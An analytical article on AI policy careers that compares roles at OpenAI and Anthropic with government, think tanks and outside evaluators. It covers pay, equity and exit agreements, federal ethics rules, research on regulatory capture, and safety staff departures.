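In 2024, Brundage saw no large gap between what companies had internally and what the public could use, and he thought public information was enough to make the case for urgent action. In June 2026, Ball pointed out that Anthropic had had early versions of its Mythos model since January. If the gap has widened, inside access is more valuable now than when Brundage gave it up.

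Ball had not yet started work, however, and joked that he could still speak "with total ignorance" of OpenAI's plans. He expected to find colleagues who disagreed in good faith, not the villains some critics describe, but this was a guess. He was also about to build a team and had a strong reason to make it sound attractive. He did say he would have resigned from the Trump administration when it declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", if he had still been there. He had written a letter to himself before entering government and was tempted to write another before joining OpenAI.

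### Separating research from lobbying

Ball's new team, Strategic Futures, is separate from OpenAI's lobbyists. The Global Affairs group, under Chris Lehane, deals with the bills and regulations the company already faces. Ball's team is supposed to look six to twelve months ahead, work closely with technical staff and develop policies for what is coming. Ball will also sit on an internal committee that makes some policy and governance decisions. He wants the team's work to be as good as any think tank's, but he accepts that he will be helping to set strategy for one company with competitors.

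Anthropic made a similar division in March 2026. It put Clark in charge of a new research body, the Anthropic Institute, as Head of Public Benefit. The Institute combines a team that tests the limits of the company's models with others that study how people use AI and how it affects the economy. Sarah Heck, who had worked at the payments company Stripe and on the National Security Council, became Head of Public Policy. Her team works on subjects where Anthropic already has a position, such as export controls, transparency about safety and protecting households from higher energy bills. Someone who wants to investigate open questions would therefore fit better at the Institute than on Heck's team, which would probably better suit someone who wants to change laws.

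The Institute can publish information that outsiders cannot get. In a June 2026 podcast interview, transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, Clark said that Anthropic's engineers were writing about eight times as much code as they had between 2021 and 2024. Governments need figures like this to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic (2026) also expects the Institute's research to influence the company's decisions and inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit.

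Clark says the aim is to tell "the whole story", including the bad parts, but neither of Anthropic's announcements gives the Institute's staff the right to publish over management's objections. In the same interview, Clark would not give details of Anthropic's talks with the government over access to its latest models because they were still going on. An outside researcher would have been free to discuss the talks but would have known much less about them. As a co-founder, Clark has a larger stake in his employer's reputation than Brundage or Ball did.

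### Outside evaluators

A few organisations offer an option between working for an AI company and studying it from a distance. METR and Apollo Research, for example, evaluate AI models and have tested some of OpenAI's. Their staff can learn more about a new model than an ordinary think tank researcher can, without working for its developer, so they face less of the trade-off that Brundage described in 2024.

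Evaluators lack an insider's influence, however. They may find out what a model can do, but Ball expects to help decide how OpenAI uses one. They also generally need a company's permission to test a model before its release, so they may hesitate to publish anything that would annoy the company. There are very few of these posts, and most will probably go to people who can test models, so a lawyer or former congressional aide cannot count on getting one.

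In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Ball connected the lack of rules on companies' internal use of models with the lack of a robust system of auditing or independent verification. If such a system develops, outsiders could learn about some of the decisions that Ball joined OpenAI to be close to.

### How far to trust four careers

All four men reached senior positions, and none of them describes being stuck in a junior one. They also come from a small circle. Brundage and Clark worked on the same team at OpenAI, and 80,000 Hours interviewed both of them and Collins. Podcast hosts are much less likely to invite people who moved into a company or a government office and achieved little.

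All four also gave their reasons in public, mostly at times when speaking frankly could have hurt them. Brundage published his in the week he left OpenAI, and Ball gave his shortly before he started there. Clark has spoken only as an executive of the company he was describing. Collins had left both DeepMind and the White House, so he was probably the freest of the four to speak frankly, but his account is from 2023 and covers only a year in government. He advised anyone considering a move to find someone whose job is as close as possible to the one they want and ask what the days are like. For a junior applicant, that means someone junior, preferably a person who has recently left and can talk in private.

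## Pay, equity and the charge that company policy staff are captured

Company policy jobs usually pay more than the alternatives, though the salary gap is smaller than some experienced people might expect. Federal pay is the easiest to check. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* gives Washington rates on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal civil servants. Someone with a master's degree often starts at grade 9, which pays $70,623. An experienced policy analyst at grade 14 starts at $143,913, and the scale's maximum is $197,200.

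The companies advertise mostly for experienced people. OpenAI's *Public Policy Manager, Global Affairs* (2026) offers $171,000 to $280,000, plus equity (shares or similar rights in the company) and possibly a bonus. OpenAI offers $252,000 to $280,000 for someone to lead its work with Congress. Anthropic has advertised one policy job at $230,000 and another at $265,000 to $295,000. Its *Manager, National Security Policy* (2026) starts at $295,000, nearly $100,000 above the federal pay ceiling.

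Neither Congress nor think tanks have a common pay scale. Each congressional office sets its own salaries, but the House and Senate publish what they pay each aide, so an applicant can look up an office's salaries before an interview. Nonprofit think tanks disclose the pay of their leaders and best-paid staff in tax filings, so the filings are little help to a junior researcher.

### Five years in each workplace

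The table compares pay for someone with enough experience for either OpenAI's policy manager job or a grade 14 federal post. It assumes that every pay scale stays at its 2026 level and that the civil servant gets the normal step increases. A flat federal scale is realistic for at least one more year, since My Federal Retirement projects no general rise in federal pay in 2027. The figures for Congress and think tanks are round assumptions, so a real offer would be a better number to use.

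| Workplace | Annual salary | Salary over five years | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive branch, grade 14 | $143,913, rising to $158,306 | About $763,000 | None |
| Congressional committee | $130,000 (assumed) | $650,000 | None |
| Think tank | $120,000 (assumed) | $600,000 | None |
| OpenAI, policy manager | $171,000 to $280,000 | $855,000 to $1.4 million | Yes, amount not advertised |
| Anthropic, lowest policy salary above | $230,000 | $1.15 million | Yes, amount not advertised |

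At the bottom of OpenAI's range, the policy manager earns only about $92,000 more than the civil servant over five years, and the civil servant also qualifies for a federal pension. At the top of the range, the gap is about $637,000.

Beginners more often choose between government and a think tank. A grade 9 recruit promoted every year until grade 13 would earn about $506,000 over five years, but that is a fast rate of promotion. A congressional aide who averaged $65,000 a year would earn $325,000 over the same period.

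Equity could easily matter more than any of these differences. Suppose the OpenAI recruit also receives shares valued at $400,000. They would be worth $200,000 if the share price halved and $1.2 million if it tripled. An applicant should probably decide whether the job would be worth taking without the shares, and then consider how much the shares might affect their judgement.

### How equity and exit terms bind staff

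Employees' equity vests, meaning that they earn it in stages, commonly over four years, so someone who leaves after two may forfeit half. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell without its permission. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so DeepMind policy staff who hold Alphabet shares know what they are worth and can sell them. OpenAI may soon be publicly traded too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported in August that the company expected to sell shares to the public.

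Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifetime non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements to keep equity that had already vested, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. The practice went back to at least 2019, and for many employees the equity was most of what they had earned. It became public after Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and told a journalist at Vox. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. What former OpenAI staff said or left unsaid in those years may therefore not reflect their full views.

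### Moving between companies and government

Equity can also keep someone out of the government work they know best. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars executive branch officials from taking part in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. Such a matter can include a rule aimed at one identifiable industry, so an official with OpenAI shares would probably have to stay out of work on rules for testing frontier models.

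The official can sell the shares, ask for a waiver or recuse, which means taking no part in the matter. Recusal makes little sense for someone hired to work on frontier AI. Selling removes the financial conflict, and officials who have to sell can often postpone the tax on their gains, but a private company may not allow a sale when the official needs to make one. Even a new official with no shares normally has to avoid matters involving a former employer for a year.

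Under Section 207, former executive branch officials can never represent a company to the government on a specific contract, investigation or similar matter that they worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials also face a one-year ban on lobbying their old agency, and the most senior face two years. They can still take a company job immediately and advise colleagues behind the scenes. Section 208 doesn't cover congressional staff, but the better-paid ones face one-year limits on lobbying after they leave.

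### What experts mean by capture

People can obey all of these rules and still help industry get its way. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Both conditions must hold, so it isn't capture when a company persuades officials to adopt a good rule, or when officials write a bad rule without industry's help.

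The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society, four of them with Europeans. They showed the experts a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. The influence of industry money on academics came up in 10, and companies' control of information, such as withholding facts about a model's training data, came up in nine.

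Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hurt competitors. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because complying would cost them little and rivals would have to match them. Anthropic's argument for SB 53 was similar, though the motive alone does not show whether this was capture.

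Wei and colleagues used a small, non-random sample and approached nobody then working at a developer of general-purpose AI, so company policy staff had no chance to reply. They also left out cases in which industry influence helped the public. The counts are a guide to what informed outsiders feared in early 2024, before the US had any binding rules to enforce.

In a later study, researchers from four universities found 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles published around major AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. They counted 249 instances, most often attempts to shape public debate or get around existing law. They want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which goes well beyond what most of the 2024 interviewees believed. But an article about a company's tactics doesn't establish that those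 tactics made policy worse.

### Do safety-minded staff lend credibility without influence?

Critics aim the charge of safety-washing at the staff themselves. When people known for their caution join an AI company, outsiders trust it more, but its leaders still decide what positions it takes. Staff who disagree can't say so in public while they work there, so their silence looks like agreement. Critics conclude that these people add to the company's credibility without having much influence over it.

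Companies do want credible people to speak for them. OpenAI's *US External Affairs Associate, Global Affairs*, an advertisement for a Washington job, describes campaigns built partly on "trusted validators" who help communities understand AI. OpenAI has also hired people with impressive government records, including Anna Makanju, a national security official under President Obama, and Ronnie Chatterji, who advised both the Obama and Biden White Houses (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Both were well qualified for the work, so their hiring is weak evidence of safety-washing. Nobody seems to have measured how much trust a company gains from such staff.

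The evidence that leaders control policy research is stronger. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, the company broke up his AGI Readiness team. Its economists moved to a group under Chatterji, and the other researchers joined various teams. Meyer says Brundage had already lost some near-term policy work to Makanju and Chris Lehane, and suggests that losing the economists may have finally prompted him to leave, though Brundage did not give this as a reason. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left soon afterwards and told colleagues that she could now do more for safety from outside.

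Some of the team's projects went to Joshua Achiam's new Mission Alignment team, whose job was to promote OpenAI's stated aim of benefiting all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded that team too, moving its seven employees elsewhere and making Achiam "chief futurist". By mid-August he had left the company, along with its heads of ethics and safety.

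OpenAI may have had ordinary business reasons. Axios attributed that summer's wider leadership changes to strategy, and one of its sources called them an overdue clearing out of underperformers. Researchers who change teams may also keep some influence. But anyone joining a policy research team at OpenAI should assume the team could disappear within two years.

Policy staff have even less control over political spending. In 2023, industry employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. Companies and their executives have since put large sums into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it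 was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic's employees can also contribute to their own political action committee. Anthropic's *Political Programs Manager* (2026) is a job advertisement for someone to run that committee in close cooperation with the company's government relations team. Industry money therefore goes to both sides of the argument, but a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic may end up associated with a campaign he or she dislikes.

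### How freely staff can disagree

Sam Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, for an October 2023 paper about how companies and governments can make their promises about AI believable. The paper contrasted OpenAI's release of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Regulators were investigating OpenAI at the time, and Altman complained that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. According to Obsolete, he reportedly tried to remove Toner from the board. The board fired Altman that November, but he was back within days and Toner left.

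Researchers have described pressure too. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a chilling effect on publishing about the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what could be published. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI's economic research team to the evaluator METR in 2025 (METR, *Tom Cunningham*; Cunningham's CV). Wired reported that he had told colleagues about a tension between doing rigorous research and advocating for the company. Both men had left before their complaints became public.

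A dispute in October 2026 is harder to judge. OpenAI parted with three safety researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reported. Achiam thought OpenAI had explained too little, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but said the kind of information these three had mishandled mattered a great deal. Until OpenAI discloses what kind it was, outsiders can't tell whether the company punished a serious leak or discouraged legitimate contact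 with auditors.

Most of these cases come from OpenAI, which may partly reflect how closely journalists watch it, but Anthropic has had public resignations too. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February with a letter about how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions". Sharma did not say what prompted the decision. In the same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a *New York Times* essay that criticised its advertising plans.

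### What inside staff have achieved

Safety-minded staff at AI companies have some influence, and some can point to more concrete results than most outside researchers can. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to 凤凰网. SB 53 gives the wording of such frameworks legal force, and Anthropic helped with the bill itself.

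Robinson nevertheless resigned in October 2026. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson's view that the company "has thrived by trial and error". His experience suggests that policy staff can write important rules and still have little effect on how fast their colleagues work.

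Some readers of Robinson's essay wanted people who resign for reasons of conscience to disclose how much equity they hold and have sold. That is a fair request, since speaking out is easier after making a fortune. But having made money doesn't make their criticism wrong, and current employees who defend the company usually own shares too.

Leaving has a downside for everyone else. By Kokotajlo's count, about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety, and only about 16 remained by August 2024. Obsolete argues that if a company's leaders will never listen, a critic who resigns loudly and scares off other careful people does little harm. If they might listen, the company loses the people most likely to object. In a farewell message, Brundage told colleagues that people nearly always overestimate the risks of raising concerns, and that they had an obligation to raise them. He was senior and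 well known, so a new recruit might find speaking up harder.

### Donors, fellowships and officials

Think tanks have a similar problem. Donors can benefit from a researcher's reputation and decide which projects get money, and a researcher may hesitate to criticise them. Several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that industry money could influence think tanks much as it does universities. The study's lead author was a fellow at RAND, a large think tank, and the paper acknowledges funding from "RAND supporters" without naming them. Readers can't check whether any of those donors had a stake in the findings, but that is no reason to reject the findings.

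Philanthropic money may not be independent of the companies either. Anthropic's job posting *Engineering Manager, Public Sector* lists optional matching of donated equity as a staff benefit. If employees give shares to AI policy groups, those groups will have a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

Donor-funded fellowships put outside money closer to lawmakers. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was paying for fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics said that a funder with ties to leading AI companies was drawing lawmakers' attention towards speculative future dangers and away from present harms. Horizon denied that it used its fellows to push particular policies. Even a sincere fellow can affect the agenda, because a busy office tends to work on what its only AI expert knows about.

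Technology companies have funded congressional fellows too. The former staffer in the 2024 study thought extra technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be because experts spot unworkable ideas or because they share the industry's assumptions, and it is probably some of both. Fellows should find out who pays them and whether the funder has any say in where they work.

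Officials without outside funding may still have a future employer in mind. One expert expected companies to compete for whoever wrote the first AI rules. Another recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. The company later had two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI, when every other company had at most one. A third said that government ethics reviews are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because the reviewers don't know what the jobs involve. Section 208 requires executive branch officials to step aside from matters affecting a company once they start negotiating for a job there, but it doesn't cover those who merely hope to work in the industry one day.
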